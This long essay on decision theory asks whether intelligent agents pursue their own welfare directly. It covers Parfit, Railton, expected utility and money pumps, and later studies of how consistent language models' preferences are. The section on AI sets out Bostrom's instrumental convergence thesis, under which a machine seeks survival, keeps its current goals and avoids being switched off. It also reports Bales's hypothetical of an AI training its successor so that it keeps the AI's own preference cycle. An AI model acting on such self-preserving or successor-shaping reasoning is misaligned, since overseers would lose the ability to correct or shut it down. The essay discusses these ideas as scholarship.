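# Whether Intelligent Agents Always Pursue Their Future Welfare Directly

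## What it means to pursue one's future welfare directly

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. It usually models an intelligent agent as one that picks, at every choice, the act with the best expected results for its aim. Much everyday behaviour doesn't seem to fit this model. People restrict their own future choices, follow crude rules when they could work out a better answer, and say things they know to be slightly wrong.

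For example, a woman whose watch reads 3:08 may tell a stranger who asks the time that it is "ten past three". Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, set out possible explanations for such rounding and tested them on passers-by in France. She may be lazy, since the rounded time is easier to read off a watch face that marks only every fifth minute. She may be prudent, since her watch could be a minute or two out and a rounded answer commits her to less. Or she may be considerate, since a round number takes less effort to process and a stranger with an appointment at 3:30 loses nothing by the two minutes. Rounding is at best a weakness that listeners tolerate if her aim is to speak the strict truth, but it may be the best thing she could do if her aim is to be useful to the stranger.

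The verdict therefore depends on what she is after, and on what an observer counts as a cost.

### Three claims in one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Some philosophers include beings that cannot form intentions. An agent's welfare is how well its life goes for that agent, now and later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* connects welfare with what is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else.

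Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished three theories. Hedonists identify a person's welfare with happiness. Desire-fulfilment theorists identify it with getting what one wants over one's life. On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge or the development of one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit pointed out that all plausible versions of these theories make happiness at least part of welfare. They also give equal weight to every part of a person's future. A toothache next year may count for less than one today because it is less certain to happen, but not because it is further off. Someone who books a painful dental appointment to avoid worse pain later is pursuing her welfare in this sense, while someone who takes the nearest pleasure may not be.

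To describe an agent as pursuing its future welfare directly is to make three claims at once:

- The agent's aim is its own future welfare.
- Its acts are the best available for that aim.
- It finds those acts by consulting the aim at each choice.

These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them can be true while another is false. Parfit described a man who steals whenever he believes he will get away with it. The man cares about his own welfare and checks every opportunity against it, but he misjudges the risks and the police often catch him, so he would have been better off being honest. Parfit attributed this failure to the thief's incompetence, not to his aim.

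A driver who wants a long and healthy life fastens her seat belt out of habit while paying attention to the radio. Her welfare is her aim, and nothing else she could do then would serve it better, but she doesn't think about that aim when she fastens the belt.

Suppose a father walks his daughter to school because he enjoys her company and wants her to arrive safely. The walk is also the best thing he could do in that half hour for his own health and happiness, but his welfare is not why he does it. He may even know that the walk is best for him, since, as Parfit observed, a person can help someone out of love while knowing that helping is also best for himself.

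In the remaining, less obvious combination, a person constantly considers her own welfare, but it is not what she ultimately cares about. For example, a woman with a heart condition weighs every meal and every flight of stairs by its effect on her health, but only because she wants to live long enough to raise her son. In Parfit's terms, an ultimate aim is one that a person has for its own sake, while an instrumental aim is a means to something else. Wealth is an instrumental aim for most people, and health is one for this woman.

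The woman with the watch is also a mixed case. In the second or two before she replies, she is probably thinking of the stranger's convenience, if anything, and it would be odd to suppose she is calculating anything about the rest of her life.

### Utility and the idealised optimiser

Decision theorists mostly work with utility, which differs from welfare. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by an agent's preferences, whatever those preferences concern. Nineteenth-century utilitarians used the word for pleasure or happiness, but to most decision theorists today "A has greater utility than B" means only that the agent prefers A to B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a man who would sacrifice his life to save his child. The child's survival has the higher utility for him, even though he would not be alive to benefit from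 it. An agent can therefore maximise its utility while damaging its welfare, so evidence that people maximise utility is not by itself evidence that they are selfish.

When an agent does not know which outcome will follow, each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome on the supposition that the agent does A, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. The encyclopedia's worked example is a choice about an umbrella. A woman is planning a long walk and there is a 60% chance of rain. She would rather stay dry than get wet, and she would rather not carry an umbrella for nothing. Her utilities are as follows.

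| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | Dry but encumbered: 5 | Dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | Wet: 0 | Dry and unencumbered: 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it is therefore the better choice given her own preferences.

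The same arithmetic works for welfare, with benefits to the agent in place of utilities. Suppose an act has a nine in ten chance of bringing a person some benefit and a one in ten chance of bringing him a harm twice as large. Its expected benefit is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 times the possible benefit. According to the self-interest theory of rationality, which Parfit set out and examined, the rational act in a risky case is the one with the greatest expected benefit to the agent.

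An idealised optimiser is a model agent that always picks the act with the highest expected utility and can think without limit, using no time or resources. No real agent is like this, and theorists can idealise to different degrees. *Ideal agent*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the structure of agents, lists several possibilities, including the best agent that a computer could run at all and the agent that maximises utility given a simplified picture of the world. It concludes that there is no single ideal agent. What counts as ideal depends on which limits the theorist keeps.

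### A standard for judging acts and a procedure for choosing them

The expected utility formula ranks acts. Whether an agent should work through the formula before acting is a separate question, and much of the argument about direct pursuit depends on this distinction.

Critics of utilitarianism objected that nobody could calculate all the consequences of every act for every person. Most utilitarians have replied that their principle is a standard for what makes an act right, not a procedure for deciding what to do. Jeremy Bentham, who proposed a calculus of pleasures and pains, did not expect it to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* offers two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but a golfer does not calculate the forces before she swings. Total return is the standard for a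 good investment, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone.

A standard can imply that people should not use it as a procedure. If people who try to calculate the best act tend to miscalculate, then by the standard of best results they should often do something else, such as follow a rule. Some critics find this self-refuting, or complain that a standard has no force if people ignore it when they decide. The usual answer is that people can still use the standard to compare procedures and revise them as they learn more. That seems right as far as it goes. The investor looks at total return when she chooses the index fund, and perhaps once a year after that, rather than every morning.

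Peter Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), applied the distinction to a person's own happiness by separating two views that are both called hedonism. Subjective hedonism is the view that one should, whenever possible, try to work out which act will contribute most to one's happiness, and then do it. Objective hedonism is the view that one should do whatever would in fact contribute most to one's happiness, even if this means not thinking about one's happiness at the time. A person can accept the objective view and reject the subjective one.

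Pursuing an aim directly means choosing each act by asking which act best serves that aim. Pursuing it indirectly means serving it through rules, habits, commitments or other aims, without considering it at each choice. An agent can use either procedure well or badly.

Railton proposed a counterfactual test for whether an agent still has an aim that he is not consulting: he has it if he would not act as he does were acting that way incompatible with the aim. Railton's example is a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach advises him to think less about his performance and more about the play itself. He learns to do so, comes to love the game for its own sake, and wins more often. Winning is still an aim of his, because he would have dropped the new approach had it not improved his play. An observer could not see this from a single match, because it depends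 on what the player would do if his results got worse.

The same gap between results and method appears in decision theory. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Dovetail notes that this describes only the agent's behaviour, and reserves the term "utility maximiser" for an algorithm that maximises utility by construction. An agent can satisfy the axioms without containing anything like such an algorithm.

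### Why an act looks like a mistake

Behaviour is apparently suboptimal when it looks worse than an available alternative, given what an observer takes to be the agent's aims, beliefs and options, and the drawbacks of each option. The umbrella example shows how much this judgement depends on each of these assumptions.

Suppose the woman assigns a utility of 8 to staying dry without carrying the umbrella, 4 to carrying it and 2 to getting wet. She ranks the outcomes in the same order as before, but taking the umbrella now has a utility of 4, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. An observer who knows only how she ranks the outcomes therefore cannot tell whether she has chosen wrongly.

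Her beliefs can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the utilities are those in the table, but she has read a forecast with a 30% chance of rain. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 7, compared with 5 for taking it. If she leaves it and it rains, she has chosen correctly by the standard of expected results but not by the standard of actual results. Railton defined his terms by actual outcomes, but remarked that the argument would be virtually the same with expected ones.

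Identifying a person's options raises a similar difficulty. Railton counted an act as available to someone only if he would succeed at it if he tried. A passer-by may wonder why the woman did not bring a pocket umbrella, not knowing that she does not own one.

The most serious error is to leave out a drawback. With the second set of utilities, an observer who does not realise that umbrellas are a nuisance to carry would value walking dry with an umbrella at 8, the same as walking dry without one. He would conclude that taking the umbrella gives her 8 whatever the weather, while leaving it gives her 8 in sunshine and only 2 in rain. Leaving it would then look like a dominated option, one that is no better than another in any case and worse in at least one. Choosing a dominated option is one of the clearest signs of irrationality in decision theory, but here she seems to do so only because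 the observer has overlooked the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. Someone who judges the answer "ten past three" only by its two minutes of inaccuracy makes the same mistake, because he ignores the effort it takes the listener to process the answer.

Many of the disadvantages that observers miss come from instrumental constraints, which are facts about an agent's situation that change which means serve its aim best. Examples include limited time, the need to be trusted and a listener's limits. A traveller with two minutes before her train has good reason to buy the first sandwich she sees, but the same purchase might be careless if she had an hour to spare.

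This kind of reasoning can make any blunder look optimal if the observer is free to add drawbacks, beliefs and constraints after the fact. The claim that the agent chose well then has no content. Adding a drawback is useful only if there is other evidence for it, such as a change in the agent's behaviour when the drawback is removed.

### The main explanations

Theorists have explained apparently suboptimal behaviour in several ways. Some hold that the ideal model is sound and that intelligent agents are close enough to idealised optimisers for it to describe them well. Others, including Parfit, argue that an agent can fare better if it is not always motivated by its own welfare. A third group holds that following a crude rule may be the best use of limited time, memory and computation. On one view about speech, speakers simplify because their listeners have limited attention and background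 knowledge, and do better with a simple message than an exact one. Finally, some hold that real agents have aims other than their own welfare, or do not optimise anything.

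## The view that intelligent agents are well modelled as ideal optimisers

On this view, people, firms and machines have limited ability to think, but capable ones end up choosing much as an idealised optimiser would, so the model predicts their behaviour well. Defenders of the view argue mainly that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return, and that agents that keep losing in this way tend to learn better or go out of business. If that is right, an observer who thinks an intelligent agent has chosen badly should first suspect that they have misjudged its aims, what it knows, or how much its options demand of it.

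### From consistent preferences to expected utility

The first reason starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It concerns preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), sets out four axioms for such preferences:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
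- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble on A to a gamble on B, provided that the chance of winning is the same and both gambles give the same third prospect otherwise.

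These axioms let us assign utilities to outcomes. For example, a man might prefer a fortnight by the sea to a weekend there, and the weekend to staying at home. We can give the fortnight a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that he is indifferent between the certain weekend and some gamble between the fortnight and staying at home. If that gamble has a 60% chance of the fortnight, the weekend has a utility of 0.6.

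Suppose a friend offers him a raffle ticket with a 50% chance of winning the weekend. By independence, he can replace the weekend with a 60% chance of the fortnight, which he likes equally well, so the ticket is as good as a 30% chance of the fortnight (0.5 × 0.6). The ticket's expected utility is also 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0). He will therefore choose it over a ticket with a 25% chance of the fortnight.

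Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms. For each such agent, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one prospect to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The values 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that a trader can exploit anyone who breaks them. Suppose a woman prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, which violates transitivity. She will pay 1 penny to exchange any of these for the one she prefers. She starts with an apple and 10 pence, then swaps the apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying 1 penny each time. She now has the apple she began with and 7 pence. Each swap looked like an improvement to her, but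 she would have been better off refusing all three.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The trader can repeat the cycle for as long as the agent keeps the same preferences and has money left. The agent might also face the same choices in the same order through ordinary events, without meeting a trader.

### Acting as if one had calculated

The economist Milton Friedman gave the second reason in his essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that one could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that the player knows the equations for the paths of the balls, measures the angles exactly by eye and solves the equations instantly. The player does none of this and may know no physics. But if he could not reach much the same result by some means, he would not be an expert.

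Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. Managers may set prices by habit, imitation or chance. Firms whose methods happen to give roughly the results of maximising profits will prosper and expand, while the others will lose money and can survive only with continued outside funding. An economist can therefore predict what surviving firms do by treating them as if they maximised profits. Friedman thought that theorists should judge this assumption by its predictions, not by whether it describes how managers think.

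This defence of the ideal model is attractive because it assumes little about the agent. The agent can reason, follow a rule or copy its neighbours, so long as something removes the agents that choose badly.

### The version of the argument about AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence have used similar reasoning to predict how machines much more capable than today's would behave. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two theses that often accompany this reasoning. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

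According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently, so in principle a clever agent and a dim one could each have almost any goal. A very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. An intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals.

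Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine that calculates pi will produce more digits if nobody switches it off and it has more computers.

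Neither thesis treats the agent's own welfare as its goal. The machine that calculates pi has a reason to survive only so that it can calculate more digits, and it might have little reason to preserve itself if a copy could do the work equally well. Bostrom also discussed a man imagined by Parfit who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom pointed out that the man could still be excellent at planning. He could therefore be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, so high intelligence does not guarantee concern for one's own future.

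Bostrom's theses concern what agents want, while a separate argument, which Bales traces to the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns how consistently they will pursue it. On this argument, developers will work hard to make AI systems competent. They will keep and improve the systems that perform well and abandon the rest, probably using AI to speed up the process. Falling for money pumps is a kind of incompetence, so this work should remove it. If avoiding money pumps requires obeying the axioms, then sufficiently advanced systems will obey them and behave as if they were maximising expected utility.

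### Gaps in the argument from exploitation

Because utility is not welfare, an agent can obey all four axioms without pursuing its own welfare. Even the preferences of the man who ignores future Tuesdays could satisfy every axiom at any one time.

Friedman's argument, like the theorem, concerns only what an agent does. That is enough to predict billiard shots, but it does not show whether the agent pursues its aim directly.

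There is also a dispute about whether agents need complete preferences to avoid exploitation. Consider a graduate with job offers from a law firm and an orchestra. She prefers neither job, but she isn't indifferent between them either, because an extra £500 from the law firm would not make her prefer it. If she starts with the law offer that includes the £500, she might exchange it for the orchestra's offer, since she does not prefer the one she has. For the same reason, she might then exchange the orchestra's offer for a law offer without the £500, which she likes less than the offer she started with.

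The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), replied that such an agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the law job with the £500, the graduate would refuse the law job without it and stay with the orchestra. Her preferences would remain incomplete, but she would lose nothing. Thornley also observed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms and does not prove that an agent who breaks them must end up with a dominated option.

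Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose of modelling how an AI system behaves, rather than how it decides, but he does not develop the point. The idea has some appeal, because someone who watched the graduate refuse the second exchange would think she preferred the orchestra. But if she had started with the orchestra's offer, she might have exchanged it for the law job without the £500. Her policy keeps her as safe as an expected utility maximiser, but she does not behave like one, because no single ranking of the three offers predicts both choices.

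Bales, drawing on a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, reports that nobody has constructed a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing involves an agent that will not accept even the smallest risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk, and would pay the same penny to remove a risk of one in a billion. Each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent has no guaranteed loss, though its caution may seem excessive. The threat of exploitation therefore does not establish all four axioms. Bales suggests that theorists could drop continuity and use a less restrictive model, or keep it as a simplifying assumption.

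### Whether competition removes poor choosers

Friedman's argument depends on how severe the consequences of bad choices are, and on whether current conditions resemble those in which the surviving agents succeeded.

Company boards are a good test of the first point, since they face strong competition and many decide by majority vote. Bales imagines a three-member board in which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, like the woman with the fruit. Boards still vote, presumably because rivals can rarely exploit such cycles or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk.

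Bales argues more generally that a money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Exploiters usually have easier methods, such as lying to the agent, threatening it or knowing more about the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Bostrom had made a similar point about agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could exploit such an agent with a set of bets, but an agent that never expects to meet one, or that has a policy of not betting, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are.

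Making an agent consistent also has drawbacks. Developers who work on removing every possible preference cycle have less time to improve the system in other ways, and no real computer can calculate expected utilities exactly when the possibilities are described in enough detail. Bales adds a more surprising drawback. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is helping to train its successor. It could make the successor consistent by giving it a preference for A over C. But the successor might then spend resources on getting A instead of C, which the first system considers worse. The first system therefore has some reason to leave the cycle in place.

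It is unclear whether greater intelligence brings greater consistency. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who noted that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans break them in various ways. One explanation is that a more intelligent creature notices more differences between situations and forms preferences about them, which gives it more opportunities to contradict itself.

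Selection can also only reward what worked in the past. Suppose a village shop has ordered the same stock every Monday for twenty years. While its customers stay the same, this may be close to the most profitable order, and an economist could predict it by assuming that the owner maximises profits. If a supermarket then opened nearby, an owner who had been calculating would change the order, but one who had been following a lucky habit might not. The economist's assumption could therefore fail when circumstances change, which is when predictions are most needed. The same could happen with AI. Bales notes that developers optimise current systems in a training environment, so one might expect those systems to resemble expected utility maximisers mainly in similar environments.

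Defenders of the model can make a more modest claim. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in 2021 that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, which is weaker than a guarantee that every advanced system will become goal-directed. Bales accepts something similar. He thinks that exploitation and competition push AI systems towards the ideal model, especially in situations they often face or where someone is likely to exploit them. They might, for instance, look like expected utility maximisers in most of their dealings with humans, an idea he credits to Yudkowsky. This position is reasonable, but it makes the model's accuracy an empirical matter that will vary between agents. The model also predicts nothing until the theorist specifies what the agent values, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

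### How consistent the choices of language models are

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are convenient for testing whether more capable agents are more consistent, because researchers can give the same model thousands of choices and compare models of very different ability. In most of this work, saying that a model prefers A to B means only that it tends to choose A over B.

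*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which started much of the recent debate, supports the ideal model. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them, repeating questions and swapping the order of the options. Random choices would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1%. A single utility scale with some random variation also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models valued gambles at closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

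The models were less consistent when they answered in their own words. Mazeika and colleagues asked each model questions such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the one with the highest utility on its own scale. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time.

When offered $1,000 now or a larger sum in one to sixty months, GPT-4o discounted later sums hyperbolically, as people commonly do. Someone who discounts this way may plan to wait for the larger of two distant rewards, then take the smaller, earlier one when it is near. Her choices at any one time can be consistent, but she gives some parts of her future more weight than others. On the theories Parfit described, a person aiming at her own welfare would give every part equal weight.

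Models can state preferences without having to act on them, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model saw 900 pairs of questions, mostly from Quora, and answered one question from each pair. More capable models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. However, some of the weaker models tended to choose whichever option was in a particular position. Without the six models most biased in this way, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, the relationship largely disappeared when the biased models were excluded. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a model that contradicts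 itself through position bias is still contradicting itself. That is a fair description of behaviour, but the weaker results without the biased models suggest that part of the trend comes from weak models handling the test badly rather than from strong models having better organised preferences.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mixture of consistency and bias. The models they tested scored between 0.957 and 1.000 on a measure of transitivity where 1 is perfect. But when two options were nearly identical, some models chose almost entirely by position or label.

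A more demanding test produced much worse results. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into ladders of seven versions each, ordered from least to most attractive. They kept 100 ladders after checking them, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, asking each question 20 times. A model with consistent preferences should, for example, choose the fifth version over an unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses the fourth over the same statement.

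On average, the models kept to this order all the way up the ladder in 59.5% of cases, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. When asked to compare two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so their failures were not simply due to misunderstanding the ladders. Performance did not improve steadily with model size. The table gives the percentage of cases in the right order for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

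| | Nano (smallest) | Mini | Standard (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.3 | 54.1 | 41.3 |
| With reasoning | 58.2 | 74.3 | 58.6 |

Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is harsh. A single dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, even if the model changed only one answer in twenty. Most of the models' results still showed a clear trend across the versions. The figures are therefore compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that one utility scale predicts most choices, but they count against the stronger claim that the scale describes the models' preferences exactly or becomes more exact as models get larger.

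The remaining inconsistency might be random noise around a single ranking, as it would be for a person who is sometimes careless. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven models. If a model has one ranking with independent noise, and it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

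Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On this account, a model resembles Bales's board, which votes inconsistently even though each member is consistent. The extra rankings need not be rival sets of values. It took nearly five rankings to account for one model's answers about which of two American cities has more people. Patchy knowledge seems a more likely explanation there, since the question has a correct answer.

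A model's consistent ranking of outcomes may have little to do with what it tries to achieve. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility scales to the choices of seven models, and the scales predicted further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won, and the model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

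The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better work, as shown by entries winning 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged a strong effort. The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, but that can't fully explain the result, because their work got worse when the promised outcome was plainly harmful. An agent that pursued the outcomes it ranked highly should have worked harder for them. The utility scales predicted which outcome these models would pick when asked, but not how well they would work to bring it about.

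## The view that welfare is better pursued indirectly

Several philosophers have argued that people, unlike an idealised optimiser, lose something by checking every act against their aim, even when they think clearly and make no mistakes. On this view, a person who wants her life to go well may do best by caring more about other things, or by keeping commitments that require some sacrifice. Some of her acts will then be worse for her than the alternatives, but they come from motives that benefit her more, over her whole life, than any others she could have.

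Part of the argument is that people seem to lose happiness by trying too deliberately to get it. The rest concerns trust, because other people decide how to treat someone by predicting what she will do.

### The paradox of hedonism

In his *Autobiography* (1873), the philosopher John Stuart Mill described a depression that began when he was twenty. He had expected to find happiness in reforming society, but he realized that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. "Ask yourself whether you are happy," he wrote, "and you cease to be so." He came to believe that people find happiness only when they focus on something other than their own happiness, such as the happiness of others or an art.

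Henry Sidgwick, who named the problem the paradox of hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), was more cautious. He thought that people who seek pleasure need not fail, and that a hedonist who understands human nature will sometimes put the aim out of mind as part of pursuing it rationally.

As Railton pointed out, this paradox is practical, not logical. Wanting to be happy is not contradictory, but people who want happiness in a certain way may get less of it. Mill's remark is about attention. Someone who stops to examine her enjoyment of a concert may spoil it. Railton was more concerned with attachment. If a man's only ultimate aim is his own happiness, he may be unable to form some of the friendships and commitments that make people happiest. He could solve the problem of attention by thinking about something else for an evening, but to solve the problem of attachment he would have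 to change what he cares about.

### Parfit's writer

Parfit extended the argument from happiness to welfare in general. He called a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating" when trying to achieve the aims it gives a person makes him achieve them less well on the whole. He set aside people like the incompetent thief, whose failures come from bad judgement. He was interested in someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him, and never misjudges this, yet would have a better life with different motives. Parfit called such a person "never self-denying".

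Someone who is never self-denying need not think constantly about his welfare. He may act out of love or curiosity whenever this would not be worse for him. Parfit's argument therefore also applies to some people who do not pursue their welfare directly.

His main example is Kate, a writer who cares most about the quality of her books. This makes her work rewarding, but it also often leads her to work until she collapses from exhaustion, and then she is depressed for a while. She would be happier if she worked shorter hours, although her books would be slightly worse. Kate is a hedonist about welfare, so she believes that working this hard is worse for her.

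The writer in Parfit's example would be happiest if she cared as much about her books as she does now but worked shorter hours. Parfit supposed that she cannot do both. She would reliably stop in time only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her, which would be worse for her than occasionally collapsing from overwork. So the best set of motives she can have leads her to overwork.

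One could object that Kate could stop working on any particular evening, since nobody forces her to stay at her desk. Parfit had two answers. If our desires and dispositions determine our acts, Kate would stop only if her desires were different, and different desires would make her life worse. If people can sometimes act against their strongest desires, Kate could stop, but it would be very hard. He compared her to a very thirsty person with a glass of iced water. That person has reason not to spill the water and reason to drink it slowly, since she would enjoy it more, but drinking slowly is much harder than not spilling it.

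The example depends on hedonism. If welfare consists in getting what one most wants, Kate's long hours may be good for her, because her strongest desire is to write good books.

### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit also gives a more extreme example, based on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber orders him to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to start shooting his children unless the man hands over the gold within five minutes.

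Both of the obvious responses are bad. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family, since they could describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber may kill one child to show that he is serious. But the man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. He drinks it, reels about the room, and says that he loves his children and therefore wants the robber to kill them. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe. Since he also seems unlikely to remember the car's number plate, the robber's best option is to leave.

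Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory. While the drug lasts, however, the man acts in plainly irrational ways and might harm himself or his children. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". He used it to reject the principle that if it is rational to acquire a motive and irrational to get rid of it, it must be rational to act on it.

### Why the theory survives

Parfit thought that the self-interest theory does not condemn itself, even if people who never act against their own interests do worse than others. According to the theory, being never self-denying is the most rational disposition, but each person's only aim is the best possible life for himself. If being never self-denying would make someone's life worse, the theory implies that he should change, if he can. If he doesn't, he has failed to follow the theory. Parfit compared him to a patient who dies after ignoring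 his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate, and whose death is no reason to criticise the advice.

Some people may be unable to do what they believe is irrational. They could change their behaviour only by changing their beliefs about what is rational, and the self-interest theory would then imply that they should try to believe a different theory. This would be difficult, as Parfit illustrated by imagining a dying man who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The hypnotist would also have to make him forget the appointment, because the man could not keep the belief if he remembered how he got it.

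An aim is self-effacing if agents achieve it better when they are not always moved by it. Parfit used the word more narrowly, for a theory that implies everyone should believe some other theory. He admitted that if the best theory of rationality were self-effacing in his sense, the truth would be "depressingly convoluted". But he saw no reason to assume that people must benefit from believing a true theory.

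On this defence, the self-interest theory remains the standard of rationality, but agents need not pursue their welfare directly. This also means that someone like Kate cannot avoid acting irrationally by that standard, because her strong desire will sometimes make her overwork, and weakening it would be worse for her than keeping it. Parfit did not count this against the theory, since the man with the robber in his house is in the same position whatever theory we accept. He later rejected the self-interest theory on other grounds, in favour of one that bases a person's reasons on what she cares about at the time.

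### Railton's sophisticated hedonist

Railton described a "sophisticated hedonist" who wants the happiest life available to him and is prepared to stop thinking about his happiness when doing so would make him happier. He might start by watching happy people who are otherwise like him. If he notices that they are loyal to their friends, he has to become a more loyal friend himself, because merely appearing loyal is not what makes them happy. So he makes an effort to attend to his friends for their own sake, deliberately at first, until he does it naturally.

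Like the tennis player who came to love the game, he would reconsider if the change did not work, for example if his friendships deteriorated or he became less happy. Railton thought the man could be quite open with himself about this.

Such a man would leave his friends if they made him unhappy, so one may doubt whether he cares about them for their own sake. Railton replied that this confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. A woman can be committed to both her husband and her child for their own sakes, even though at most one of them can come first in a conflict. Her husband's needs are reasons for her to act in themselves, not because meeting them serves some further aim. Most friendships are also conditional in some way, and can fade when a friend moves abroad. Railton added that a sensible hedonist would not reassess his marriage after every bad week, because people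 do not constantly reconsider the commitments that bring the deepest satisfaction.

Cocking and Oakley (1995) objected to Railton's parallel account of people who want to do the most good overall, and their objection applies here as well. They argued that the conditions governing a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. If so, a man who would leave his wife once she stopped making him happy has a different kind of marriage from a man who would stay, even if neither ever thinks about leaving.

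Railton had left open whether commitments with such conditions belong to the happiest lives. The happiest people might be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life if it served their other values better. A sophisticated hedonist who discovered this would have reason to stop being a hedonist of any kind.

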